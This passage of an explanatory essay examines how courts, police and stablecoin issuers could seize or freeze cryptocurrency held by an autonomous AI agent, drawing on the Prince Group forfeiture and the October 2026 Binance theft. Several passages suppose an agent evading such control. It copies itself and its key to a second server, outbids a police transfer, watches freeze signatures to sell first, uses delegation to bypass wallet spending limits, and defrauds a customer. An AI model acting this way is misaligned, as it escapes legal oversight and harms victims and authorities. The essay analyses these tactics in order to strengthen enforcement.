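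The savings at the exchange would be easier for a government to take. American states' unclaimed-property laws require a bank or other holder to hand over property to the state after its owner has shown no interest for a set period, often three to five years. The state doesn't have to prove a crime, and it usually keeps the property for the owner indefinitely. When several states could claim a debt owed to a missing person, the Supreme Court's rule in *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965) gives priority to the state of the person's last known address, and otherwise to the state where the company holding the money was incorporated. An agent with no recorded owner would have no such address, so if the rule applied to crypto accounts, Delaware might receive the savings an agent kept at an exchange incorporated there.

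However, these laws are poorly suited to an agent that is still operating. Its logins and payments keep the account from looking neglected, so the exchange may have no reason to report the account unless it notices that the customer isn't a person. The laws also depend on a holder that can hand over the property, which a self-custody wallet doesn't have.

English law has a more direct rule for some ownerless property, called bona vacantia ("vacant goods"). When an English company is dissolved, whatever it still owns passes automatically to the Crown or, in some places, to one of two royal duchies. A company run by an agent could lose all its assets this way without having cheated anyone, for example if the registrar struck it off for not filing its annual papers. Its former owners could apply to restore it, usually within six years, but the agent could not apply on its own behalf.

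The Crown's claim is less certain for coins that had never belonged to a person or company. Bona vacantia most often concerns property that had an earlier owner, such as a dissolved company or a person who died without heirs. English law also gives the finder of a lost or abandoned object a good claim against everyone except its true owner. A court might extend the Crown's right to an agent's coins to stop a hacker from keeping them, but the Crown would still need the key to move them.

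## Taking self-held bitcoin: the Prince Group forfeiture

Winning a forfeiture case makes the state the owner of bitcoin but doesn't give the state the private key. In October 2025 the US government announced that it already controlled 127,271 bitcoin that had once been in self-custody. Prosecutors link the coins to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, but have not explained how the government got them. Police can arrest Chen and prosecutors can offer him a deal, but neither would work on an AI agent. Other ways of getting a key, such as searching the places where someone stored it, don't depend on whether a person or an AI agent uses it.

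### The case against Chen's coins

On 14 October 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed fraud and money-laundering conspiracy charges against Chen and filed a civil forfeiture action against the coins, then worth about $15 billion. The action was the largest forfeiture case the U.S. Department of Justice had ever brought, according to its *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*. Prosecutors allege that the Prince Group built at least ten compounds in Cambodia, where trafficked workers befriended strangers online and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. Two of the facilities reportedly used 1,250 phones to run 76,000 social media accounts. One of Chen's associates allegedly boasted that in 2018 the group made more than $30 million a day from scams and related activities. Chen denies the charges.

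The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) alleges that Chen's associates hid the origin of the money by spending some of it on bitcoin mining, which produces new coins with no criminal history, and mixing the new coins with others. In one pattern, coins from a mining pool passed through 22 addresses into a single address, and coins from an exchange passed through 27 addresses into the same one, at similar times and in similar amounts. The FBI also examined LuBian, a Chinese mining business whose addresses received only 30% of their coins from new mining, compared with at least 80% for most mining operations.

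By December 2020 the 127,271 bitcoin were at 25 addresses. Prosecutors allege that Chen personally kept records of those addresses and their seed phrases. A seed phrase is a list of ordinary words, usually 12 or 24, from which wallet software can recalculate a private key, so anyone who copies the words can move the coins.

Civil forfeiture can reach a fugitive's property (Mondaq), so the case continued after Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026. Dozens of parties have claimed the coins. Some are victims of terrorist attacks who hold unpaid American judgments against Iran and argue that LuBian mined the bitcoin in Iran with the regime's backing. The families of people killed on 11 September 2001 accuse the government of leaving out facts that connect the coins to Iran (L33tz, *9/11 Families File Claim Over US Bitcoin Holdings*). Prosecutors reply that any Iranian connection is extremely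 tenuous. *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin* (Setty, 2026) reports that in March a judge in a separate New York case allowed hundreds of people injured in the 11 September attacks to pursue damages against Iran. That ruling gives them a reason to pursue the coins but doesn't establish that the coins are connected to Iran.

Chen has also filed a claim. On 10 March he asked Judge Rachel Kovner to dismiss the case, arguing that prosecutors had not linked the bitcoin to any crime. He also asked her to make the government explain how it took the coins. Prosecutors answered that he has no standing, even though their complaint alleges that he held the seed phrases. The dispute was still open on 24 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). By then the price of bitcoin had fallen, and the coins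 were worth roughly $9 billion.

### Competing accounts of the seizure

Prosecutors describe the seizure in only two sentences of their complaint. They state that someone transferred all the coins to new addresses after 2020 and that the United States now has custody of them. Their allegation that Chen kept seed phrases is therefore not evidence that the government used those phrases.

MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi's $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* summarises Chen's version of events. The firm is looking for clients among scam victims, but much of what it describes is visible on the blockchain. In December 2020 somebody moved more than 127,000 bitcoin out of the wallets within two hours. The coins then hardly moved until mid-2024, when they went to the addresses the government now controls. In a public notice, the government dated its seizure to 23 July 2024.

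The previous holders tried to get the coins back by attaching more than 1,400 messages to bitcoin transactions, paying tens of thousands of dollars in fees, but nobody replied. Court orders sent this way can also go unanswered. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes orders from Abu Dhabi that the exchange Binance is sending by bitcoin transaction, although no central authority can freeze the coins.

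A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of leading the 2020 hack. Another theory is that a well-meaning hacker took the coins and later gave them to the government. Ari Redbord of the blockchain research firm TRM Labs told Bloomberg that the incident could have been "a hack, an internal theft, or a government operation". The Justice Department says only that its actions were legitimate law enforcement.

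The public evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is correct. An ordinary thief would probably have spent some of the money in three and a half years, so it is slightly more likely that the taker was a government or someone afraid of being caught. The date in the notice fits a handover in 2024, but the government could have had the keys earlier and completed the formal seizure later.

Chen may not get the coins back even if he forces the government to explain how it took them. American courts generally hold that an unlawful seizure does not save property from forfeiture if the government can prove its case with untainted evidence. The explanation would be more useful to anyone asking whether the same method could take an AI agent's bitcoin than to Chen.

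### Guessing a weak key

According to Chen's motion, the private keys may have been weak enough to guess. A wallet program starts from a random number and calculates the key by a published method. A sound program picks that number from at least 2^128 possibilities (about 3.4 × 10^38). Researchers found that the tool linked to these wallets may have picked from only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion).

An attacker can try each number in turn, calculate the address it produces and check whether that address holds any bitcoin. A computer that tested 100,000 numbers a second would take about 12 hours to test 4.3 billion numbers and about 10^26 years to test 2^128.

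Guessing a key works just as well when software holds it. An agent that uses a well-tested wallet library should be safe, but one that writes its own wallet code could repeat the mistake. An agent that used a language model to generate its key might get an even weaker one, because models' outputs are partly predictable. Investigators could look for such a flaw in any agent whose code is public, including agents like TEE_HEE that run in a secure enclave.

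A government can't plan on finding a weak key, though, and thieves could find one first. If the theory about the 2020 transfer is right, whoever first found the flaw emptied all the wallets in an evening.

### Searching for keys and recovery phrases

Most keys are too strong to guess, so investigators look for where someone stored them. In November 2021 federal agents searched the Georgia home of James Zhong, who had stolen more than 50,000 bitcoin from the dark-web market Silk Road. They found devices holding the coins' keys in an underfloor safe and a popcorn tin.

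A search can also succeed without anyone entering a building. After the theft of about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, agents obtained a warrant for the cloud storage of Ilya Lichtenstein, who later admitted the hack. They decrypted a file that listed some 2,000 addresses with their private keys. The keys let them take about 94,000 bitcoin in early 2022, a week before arresting him, without needing his help or knowledge.

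This method carries over best to an AI agent. Software that signs payments needs the key, or access to a service that has it, somewhere in a computer system, whereas a person can memorise a twelve-word recovery phrase and destroy the written copy. If the agent runs on a rented server, police can serve a warrant on the hosting company and get a copy of the disk. The company could also copy the server's working memory while the agent is running, which might reveal a key that the disk stores only in encrypted form.

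Encryption is less of an obstacle when software has to restart without human help. Lichtenstein could have memorized his file's password, but an agent that restarts on its own has to get its password from somewhere, perhaps a configuration file or an online service for storing secrets. Investigators can search there too, with secure enclaves as the main exception.

The developer's records may be easier to search than the agent itself. She might have created the wallet on her laptop before moving the key to a server, or saved the seed phrase in a password manager, or sent it to a colleague. Automatic backups can preserve a key long after she has deleted the original. If the agent ever handled its key as text, it may have sent the key in a prompt to the company that supplies its language model, and the key may remain in that company's logs.

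Investigators first have to find the right computer. Since 2016 federal rules have let a judge authorise a remote search when someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location. Such a warrant could let the FBI break into an agent's server without knowing which country it was in, though that country might object.

### Deals and contempt

A suspect who hides a key well may still give it up to get a lighter sentence or to end the case. Fortune (2025) describes 69,370 bitcoin that the government seized in 2020 from another Silk Road hacker, whom prosecutors called Individual X. He had signed an agreement to forfeit them. A venture capital firm later claimed the coins, but a judge refused to stop the government from selling them.

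Prosecutors have no obvious equivalent of a plea bargain to offer an AI agent, because it faces no sentence that they could shorten. They could offer its developer a deal, which would get them the coins if she had a copy of the key. If she didn't, she might still be able to tell them where the agent stored it.

If the holder refuses to hand over the coins, a judge can jail him for contempt until he does. In Pennsylvania, H. Beatty Chadwick spent 14 years in jail for refusing to produce $2.5 million in a divorce case. A judge released him in 2009 because jail was no longer likely to change his mind. The threat of jail does not work on software, and a developer who had kept no copy of the key would have a defence. She would have to persuade the judge that she had no copy, which might be difficult if she had recently tested the wallet.

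### Can a court demand the password?

American judges disagree about whether they can make a suspect reveal a password. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling a person to testify against himself in a criminal case. It generally doesn't protect the contents of papers he wrote voluntarily, so police who find a seed phrase in a notebook can use it. Reciting the phrase from memory is more like testimony, because it reveals that the suspect knows the phrase and probably controls the coins.

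Prosecutors often rely on an exception called the foregone conclusion doctrine. They argue that if the government can already show that the suspect knows the password, disclosing it tells the government nothing new. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted a version of this argument in *Commonwealth v. Jones* (2019) but required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the password. New Jersey's supreme court allowed compelled disclosure in *State v. Andrews* (2020).

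Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to compel disclosure of a password in *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019), reasoning that a password is a product of the mind and the exception doesn't apply. Indiana's supreme court reached a similar result in *Seo v. State* (2020), which involved an order to unlock a phone. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2021, which left the disagreement unresolved.

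The Pennsylvania view protects suspects better. Under the Massachusetts rule, a suspect whom police have watched using his wallet loses the protection, even though police still need something only he knows. Under either rule, prosecutors who want the money more than a conviction can grant him immunity and compel him to speak. They then can't use his disclosure, or anything derived from it, to convict him.

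British law is harsher. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, police with the right permission can serve a notice requiring someone to disclose a key to protected information. Knowingly refusing is punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

None of these rules gives an AI agent a right to silence. The Fifth Amendment protects a "person", and no court has treated software as one, so investigators with a warrant could read an agent's files and question the model freely. If the model gave them a private key, they could check it in seconds by calculating the key's bitcoin address.

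A developer can invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege if producing the agent's key would incriminate her, but a company has no such privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that someone who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him personally. So if an LLC owns an agent's wallet and its manager has the seed phrase in the company's files, he would have to surrender it. The developer of an unincorporated agent might be able to refuse, which gives prosecutors another reason to prefer agents that operate through companies.

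### Asking a custodian

The simplest way to take coins is to ask a company that holds the key for its customer. Prosecutors allege that some of the Prince Group's money ended up at exchanges and in bank accounts, and American sanctions led financial institutions to freeze accounts belonging to Chen and the group. An exchange could also freeze an AI agent's account.

But the custodian must be willing to obey. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one Chinese exchange in the case doesn't respond to American legal demands, and Prince Group executives had discussed how little Chinese and American police cooperate. A developer who wanted to keep an agent's money away from American courts could choose such an exchange, or set up the agent to look for one.

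### Britain's powers since 2024

Amendments to the Proceeds of Crime Act that took effect on 26 April 2024 gave British police powers specific to crypto. Several of these powers suit software better than the older ones do, because they apply to objects and wallets.

Officers can seize a crypto-related item, meaning something likely to help them take crypto, such as a phone, a hardware wallet or a sheet of paper with a seed phrase on it. In a criminal investigation, they no longer have to arrest anyone first. They can then rebuild the wallet by typing the seed phrase into their own software, which recalculates the keys, and send the coins to a wallet the authorities control.

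A separate civil procedure doesn't require a prosecution. Officers can seize crypto worth at least £1,000 if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it came from crime or that someone intends to use it for crime. They can hold it for 48 hours before they need a magistrates' court to extend the detention, and a court can later order forfeiture on the balance of probabilities. If the coins are at an exchange or custodian connected to the United Kingdom, officers can ask the court to freeze the wallet, usually for up to two years.

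If police in Leeds found an agent's server, these powers would let them take the machine, look for the key and move the coins without identifying a developer. The server's location matters less once they have the key, because a seed phrase found in a notebook in Leeds would let them move bitcoin controlled by an agent running in Singapore. The freezing power would also work against an agent whose coins are held at an exchange, since the order binds the exchange as well as its customer, but it would not affect a self-custody wallet.

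In effect, Parliament removed the need to find and arrest a suspect before taking crypto. The powers still require a link to crime, though, and they don't let police read an encrypted device or take crypto without the key.

Controlling the coins doesn't settle who keeps them either. *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a British court ruled on 12 October 2026 that Chinese law determines what victims of a fraud in China can claim from its proceeds, bitcoin worth about $5.1 billion. British police had raided the suspect's London home years before the new powers existed.

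### Moving the coins before the agent does

Taking a device isn't enough if somebody else has a copy of the key. Daodu also notes that a British officer went to prison for stealing 50 seized bitcoin. The officer, Paul Chowles of the National Crime Agency, had access to a suspect's keys from an older investigation into a successor to Silk Road, and he used them before his colleagues had secured the coins. The agency at first suspected the original owner, because the blockchain showed only that someone had signed with the right key.

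An AI agent that had copied itself and its key to a second server would make this problem worse. If the copy detected that the original had stopped responding, it could empty the wallet within minutes. Investigators would do better to copy the key quietly and move the coins before switching off the server, much as investigators in the Bitfinex case took the bitcoin before arresting Lichtenstein.

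Even with the key, police could lose the coins if the agent sees their transfer coming. A bitcoin payment normally waits in public for about ten minutes before the network adds it to the ledger. Meanwhile, a copy of the agent could use the same key to sign a rival payment to another address with a higher fee, which the miners who process payments generally prefer. Police could offer a large fee themselves, or send the transaction privately to a miner so that the agent wouldn't see it in time to respond.

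## Freezing funds in a race: the Binance theft of October 2026

An issuer can freeze a stablecoin without the holder's private key, but only while the holder still has the token. A holder who acts first can exchange it for ether or bitcoin, which no company can freeze. The largest test of whether issuers can act in time came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.4 billion in crypto from the exchange Binance. Within four and a half hours, stablecoin issuers and one network's emergency committee had stopped about $2.7 billion of it. The FBI blames the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies involvement. So the thieves were almost certainly people, but they relied on software to move the money, and an AI agent could use the same methods.

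### How the thieves got in

Binance first suspected that hackers had compromised a software engineer's laptop, according to *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026). The exchange's fuller account of 3 November, summarised in Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026), describes malicious software, fraudulent recruitment approaches and stolen credentials for the systems that sign transactions. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) also points to the signing system for Binance's hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets that an exchange uses to pay withdrawals.

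The thieves exploited EIP-7702, a feature of Ethereum that lets the holder of an ordinary address delegate authority over it to a smart contract. They set up delegations to their own code, which could move Binance's crypto without going through the exchange's withdrawal checks. Binance could suspend ordinary withdrawals, but the delegations kept working until it revoked them.

The same feature could defeat the spending limits that wallet services place on AI agents. If a service refuses any payment over $1,000 but will sign a delegation, the contract that receives the authority can still empty the wallet.

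### From the first transfer to the first freeze

The thieves started at 20:05 UTC. In the first four minutes they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, worth about $296 million, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies mainly on TRM Labs' count. They emptied wallets on ten blockchains, and Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) reports that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. Given that speed, they had probably programmed the transfers in advance.

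Tether acted first. At 21:01, 56 minutes into the theft and 37 minutes after the main sweep, it froze the 971.1 million USDT that the thieves' main receiving wallet held. Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. The two freezes stopped about $1.8 billion, more than a quarter of what the thieves had taken.

The remaining freezes that night were mostly smaller. Ripple froze 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD, at 22:01, but the thieves had already sold another 48 million. The crypto company World Liberty Financial froze 27.8 million of its token, USD1, at 22:10. At 00:08 a committee called the Arbitrum Security Council moved about $30 million in ether and other tokens out of a thief's wallet.

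Before these freezes, the thieves got rid of tokens that an issuer could block. They sold about 325 million USDT for 122,300 ether, paying roughly $2,650 per ether when the market price was $2,300 to $2,350. They also deposited 60 million USDT with Aave, a lending program, and borrowed 19,760 ether against it, presumably without meaning to repay. Aave then froze the affected markets. The analytics firm Bitquery calculated that bad prices cost the thieves about $119 million in all.

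These losses help explain why so much USDT was still in the wallet at 21:01. Few buyers can take a billion dollars of tokens in half an hour, and each large sale lowers the price of the next. Even so, selling at 50 cents on the dollar would have been better for the thieves than having the balance frozen. A program designed to sell at any price would probably have sold more before Tether acted.

### What the totals count

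The published totals for the theft differ mainly because crypto prices were falling. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM Labs valued the coins at $6.36 billion when they moved and $6.23 billion at later prices. Binance estimated the total at about $6.3 billion, and the research firm Chainalysis estimated it at about $6.4 billion. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives the total only as more than $6 billion.

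The total frozen rose as more companies acted. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) gives an early figure of about $2.4 billion. Binance counted $2.54 billion at 23:35, and TRM Labs counted $2.7 billion at 00:30. The next day Binance put the total at roughly $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). On 12 November the FBI still gave the figure as "more than $2.7 billion", probably out of caution rather than disagreement.

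The individual freezes support both TRM Labs' figure and Binance's. Tether's 1.77 billion USDT, Circle's 825 million USDC and the three smaller interventions add up to about $2.7 billion at 00:30. Circle's share later grew to about $1.17 billion, which would bring the total to just over $3 billion.

On 23 November the US Department of Justice announced that it had helped with the "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of more than $2.9 billion. Bureaucracy Times points out that these categories overlap. An issuer might freeze a token in October, a court might restrain it in November, and prosecutors might then seek its forfeiture, all without Binance getting anything back.

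Elliptic, another research firm, found about $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the thieves, according to *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone, 2026). TRM Labs had counted $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin on the first night. The thieves made thousands of transactions between the two counts, but the figures are compatible because exchanging ether for bitcoin doesn't reduce the total by much.

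The table combines TRM Labs' count from the first night with Circle's later total. The amounts taken are the sums of the known parts and exclude ether that the thieves bought or borrowed afterwards.

| Asset | Taken (approximate) | Frozen or taken back | Not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | 2.46 billion | 1.77 billion | 325 million sold for ether, 60 million deposited with Aave, 300 million deposited with the lender JustLend |
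| USDC | at least 1.17 billion | 1.17 billion | unclear |
| RLUSD | 88.5 million | 40.5 million | 48 million sold |
| USD1 | at least 27.8 million | 27.8 million | unclear |
| Ether | 286,000 | 8,426 on Arbitrum | more than 420,000, including about 142,000 bought or borrowed with stolen USDT |
| Bitcoin | 18,270 | none | 18,270 |
| XRP | 233 million | none | 233 million |
| SOL (Solana's currency) | 970,500 | none | 970,500 |

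Tether therefore caught about 72% of the stolen USDT. Nobody froze any of the bitcoin.

The Bybit theft of February 2025 shows how little can be frozen when a stolen token has no issuer. The FBI attributed the theft of $1.5 billion, almost all of it in ether, to the same group. Weeks later, companies had frozen about $43 million, or 3%, and investigators eventually lost track of more than $1 billion. At Binance the comparable share frozen was about 42%. Novaknown attributes the improvement to the kind of tokens stolen rather than a better response. That probably explains most of the difference, since Tether and Circle could already block addresses in 2025. But TRM Labs has since set up an alert system, the Beacon Network, so the response may have improved a little too.

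### How a block list works

The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer to or from them. Circle can add an address to the list with a single transaction on each blockchain. The thief can still send ether from the same address, because the block covers only USDC.

A block applies only to a specific address. If a thief moves his USDC a minute before Circle blocks the old address, Circle has to trace the transfer and block the new one. The Binance launderers reportedly used a new wallet about every 25 seconds, or nearly 3,500 a day, so even an accurate list of addresses would soon be incomplete.

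On Ethereum, Tether can also destroy the USDT at a blocked address and issue the same amount elsewhere, so it can hand frozen tokens to the authorities.

Tether's procedure can also give the holder advance notice of a freeze. A freeze on Ethereum or Tron has needed more than one signature, and the first has appeared on the public ledger before the freeze took effect. In 2025 the compliance firm AMLBot found that holders had moved about $78 million between the first signature and the freeze. A person would have to be watching at the right moment, but an AI agent could check the ledger every few seconds and sell as soon as its own address appeared. Tether could remove the warning by collecting the signatures privately and publishing them together.

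Shared pools are another obstacle. The thieves deposited 300 million USDT with JustLend, which mixes its customers' deposits. If Tether had blocked JustLend's address, it would have trapped everyone else's USDT as well. An agent could keep its savings in a pool like this to make them harder to freeze, but it would then depend on whoever can pause the pool, as the thieves found with Aave.

### Networks that can move coins without the key

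The Arbitrum Security Council took ether, which has no issuer, out of a wallet without the owner's signature. Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and processes transactions more cheaply. Holders of its ARB token elect the council's 12 members, and nine members together can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. The new software can record a transfer from an address without a signature from that address's key.

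The council recovered 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB about four hours after the theft began. The amount was small because the thieves had left little on the network. The same method would work on an AI agent whose key is locked in a secure enclave, because the council doesn't need the key. An agent trying to avoid seizure would therefore have to choose its network carefully as well as protect its key.

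The validators who process transactions on some smaller blockchains have similar power. In 2022 a hacker created 2 million BNB, worth about $570 million, on a blockchain associated with Binance. Its validators halted the whole network, and Matthews reports that the hacker got away with around $115 million. In May 2025 validators on the Sui blockchain froze about $162 million by refusing to process transactions from someone who had robbed an exchange called Cetus. They later adopted a software change that moved the coins without the thief's key.

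Bitcoin and Ethereum have no such council, and far more operators would have to agree to a freeze. In November 2022, after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, nearly four-fifths of new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses. Tornado Cash users usually only had to wait longer, because other operators still included their transactions.

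Ethereum's community once reversed a theft, in 2016, by agreeing to adopt new software. The agreement took about a month, and it worked only because the thief, unlike the Binance thieves, could not move the ether at once. The contract he had stolen it from prevented him from withdrawing it for several weeks.

### The dispute over THORChain

After the first night, the thieves needed to exchange ether for bitcoin without opening an account at an exchange that might freeze it. Much of the money went through THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic that more than $600 million of the stolen crypto had passed through THORChain by late November. Elliptic cautions that the total may count some of the money more than once.

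On 31 October the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked crypto services, including the operators of the computers that run THORChain, to block those addresses. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called naming THORChain "pretty extraordinary", because the FBI rarely singles out a service. According to its website, THORChain does not "censor" transactions or check its customers' identities.

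Chad Barraford, one of THORChain's founders, defended this policy in a video on 26 November. He said that 98% of its trading was for people's own financial freedom, and that criminals would go elsewhere if THORChain shut down. Neither point justifies ignoring the FBI's list. Blocking the thieves' addresses would not affect the honest 98% or require THORChain to close. Criminals would probably find another service, but it might be slower or charge more, and the thieves had already accepted a loss of over 10% to get out of USDT.

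The operators can probably stop a swap. They jointly hold the keys to THORChain's pools, so when someone swaps ether for bitcoin, enough of them have to sign the outgoing bitcoin payment. In January 2025 they suspended THORChain's lending business because it could not pay its debts. A month later, after the Bybit theft, a few operators halted trading in ether, and others reversed the halt within minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) describes the network as having "no operator willing to freeze or reject transfers", and "willing" seems to be the right word.

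This puts THORChain in a weaker legal position than the Tornado Cash pools, which nobody could change. TRM Labs estimates that the thieves' swaps generated as much as $1 million in fees. A regulator could argue, as the CFTC did against Ooki DAO, that people who control a service and profit from it are responsible for it. In practice, it would be hard to find enough of the operators to enforce a court order, since the rest could outvote a few who obeyed.

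Launderers also sent $342 million through coinjoins, according to Elliptic. In a simple coinjoin, ten people each put one bitcoin into a joint transaction that pays one bitcoin to each of ten new addresses. Anyone can see the payments, but not which new address belongs to whom. A coordinator assembles the transaction without holding the coins. A pseudonymous person called Kruw coordinates most of the service that the launderers used. A court that could find Kruw could order Kruw to stop, but Kruw couldn't hand over the launderers' coins.

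The launderers still need someone to give them cash, such as a broker who trades outside the exchanges, and Redbord expects cashing out to take months or even years. An AI agent whose suppliers accepted bitcoin could skip that step.

### Taking ownership of the frozen USDC

For the first two weeks, the freeze on the USDC depended on Circle's cooperation with investigators. On 12 November the government obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen crypto, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). Most of that sum appears to have been USDC that never left the thieves' addresses, so "restrained" would be more accurate than the FBI's description of a seizure.

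On 23 November prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture case in Washington against the USDC, the same kind of case against property that they had used for the SafeMoon coins. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) reports that the case covers 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. That is eight more blockchains than TRM Labs counted in the theft, either because the thieves had spread the money further or because Circle blocked some addresses as a precaution. Binance and Circle agreed to keep the restraint in place. North Korea is unlikely to claim the tokens in an American court, so the government may face no more opposition than if they had belonged to an AI agent.

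According to the complaint, Circle "does not have the technical ability" to transfer the USDC from the blocked addresses. It has instead agreed to issue replacement USDC to the government if a court orders forfeiture. Circle would keep the old addresses blocked permanently so that only one set of tokens could be redeemed for dollars. Marquez notes that Circle's reports on supply and reserves will need scrutiny, because the old tokens will still exist on the blockchains.

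Circle could probably give itself the missing power, since it can replace the code behind USDC on Ethereum. It would then have to reassure all other holders that it would not use the power on them. Replacing the tokens has much the same effect without new code. It also makes the private key worthless, whether a thief or an AI agent holds it.

The forfeiture would make the United States the owner, and Binance would still have to claim the money or petition for it. The exchange has a strong case because it covered its customers' losses. People with unpaid judgments against North Korea might compete with Binance for the money, as holders of judgments against Iran have done in the Prince Group case. Otto Warmbier's parents, for example, won a $501 million judgment in 2018 over his torture and death. These creditors would have to show that the tokens belonged to North Korea, but a thief does not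 normally own what he steals.

Binance has also gone to court in Abu Dhabi. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the court ordered 18 firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the stolen tokens frozen and scheduled another hearing for 1 December. The order makes it riskier for a firm to release the tokens. According to Stone, American prosecutors warned that ending Circle's freeze "would return control of the funds to the suspected hackers".

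### What the GENIUS Act requires

Tether and Circle were able to freeze funds on 29 October because they had chosen to build block lists. The GENIUS Act, which takes effect by 18 January 2027, makes the ability to freeze funds a legal condition of issuing a stablecoin in the United States.

Under the act, a company may issue a payment stablecoin only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and will comply. Such an order must come from a federal court or an authorised federal agency acting under federal law, and it can require the issuer to seize, freeze or burn tokens, or to prevent their transfer. It must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to legal challenge. Issuers must also follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to block transactions that violate federal or state law.

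The act leaves open how an issuer should comply with an order to burn tokens if its contract can only block them. Regulators might accept the kind of replacement Circle has offered, or require issuers to change their code.

The act also reaches foreign issuers indirectly. Tether is based in El Salvador, but American exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless the company can and will obey lawful orders. An issuer that ignored American courts would lose access to a large market.

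The act does not require an issuer to freeze money within a set number of minutes. If prosecutors had needed a court order before Tether acted, the thieves would have had much longer than 37 minutes. A fast freeze still depends on the issuer's voluntary cooperation, and an issuer might refuse if it feared the holder would sue.

The rules also depend on the token having an issuer that can block addresses. An unchangeable program issues LUSD, a dollar-pegged token backed by deposits of ether, and nobody can block an address that holds it. An AI agent could keep its dollars in LUSD, but far less LUSD than USDC is in circulation, so an agent with $50 million would have trouble buying or selling that much without moving the price.

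### A faster holder and a quieter one

An AI agent with less to sell could avoid a freeze more easily than the Binance thieves could. If it had stolen $2 million in USDT, it could exchange all of it for ether in a few transactions within a minute or two, probably losing less than 1%. Tether would have nothing left to freeze by the time the victim noticed. In the Binance theft, Tether froze funds before the thieves could sell them, partly because they had so much to sell. Faster software would reduce that problem but not remove it.

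The victim of a small theft would also get less help. Several issuers, research firms and federal agencies responded immediately to the Binance theft because it was the largest crypto theft on record. Someone who lost $2 million might spend the first hour trying to reach a person at Tether.

Issuers could respond faster by automating freezes. The Beacon Network already alerts its members, more than 30 exchanges and crypto services, when North Korean money reaches them, so that they can stop it before it is withdrawn. An issuer's software could similarly block an address as soon as a trusted exchange reported a theft. A false report could do harm, for example by freezing a company's payroll, but the issuer could reverse the freeze, unlike a payment to a thief. An automatic hold that expired after a few hours unless a person confirmed it would be a reasonable compromise for large transfers.

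Faster freezes would make no difference to an agent that gives nobody cause for alarm. An agent that earns $3,000 a day writing software would have about $3.3 million after three years. No victim would report it, and no court would have grounds to order a freeze of its stablecoins. It could exchange each day's earnings for bitcoin at the ordinary price, without the 10% loss that the thieves accepted. If it then defrauded a customer of $40,000 in USDC, Circle might freeze the $40,000, but it could not freeze the savings already held in bitcoin.

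## Cutting off spending: agent payments, bank accounts and computing bills

If an AI agent converts its earnings to bitcoin, no issuer can freeze them, but the agent still has to buy things, above all time on the computers that run it. If nobody will accept its bitcoin, the coins are of little use to it, even though no court has seized them. A bank or card company can easily refuse an agent's payments because it controls the account and knows who owns it. Newer payment systems let software pay a website directly, so an agent can avoid some of the companies that could refuse its payments.

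### One purchase on x402

The most widely used of these systems is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had been almost unused. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the x402 foundation started in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

Say an agent wants a satellite image that costs five cents. Coinbase's documentation describes how such a purchase works:

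1. The agent requests the image from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the price, the seller's address and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move five cents of USDC to that address, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The seller sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a payment processor that checks whether it is valid.
5. The seller prepares the image, the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the seller delivers the image.

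The agent never opens an account with the seller, and no human has to approve the purchase.

If the agent uses a wallet company, that company can refuse to sign at step 3. A court would have to word its order carefully, because an order to block "transactions" from the wallet might leave the agent free to keep buying. Privy, which supplies such wallets, warns that a check on ordinary transactions would miss x402 payments, since the agent only signs a message and the facilitator sends the transaction. An agent that holds its own key can sign without a wallet company.

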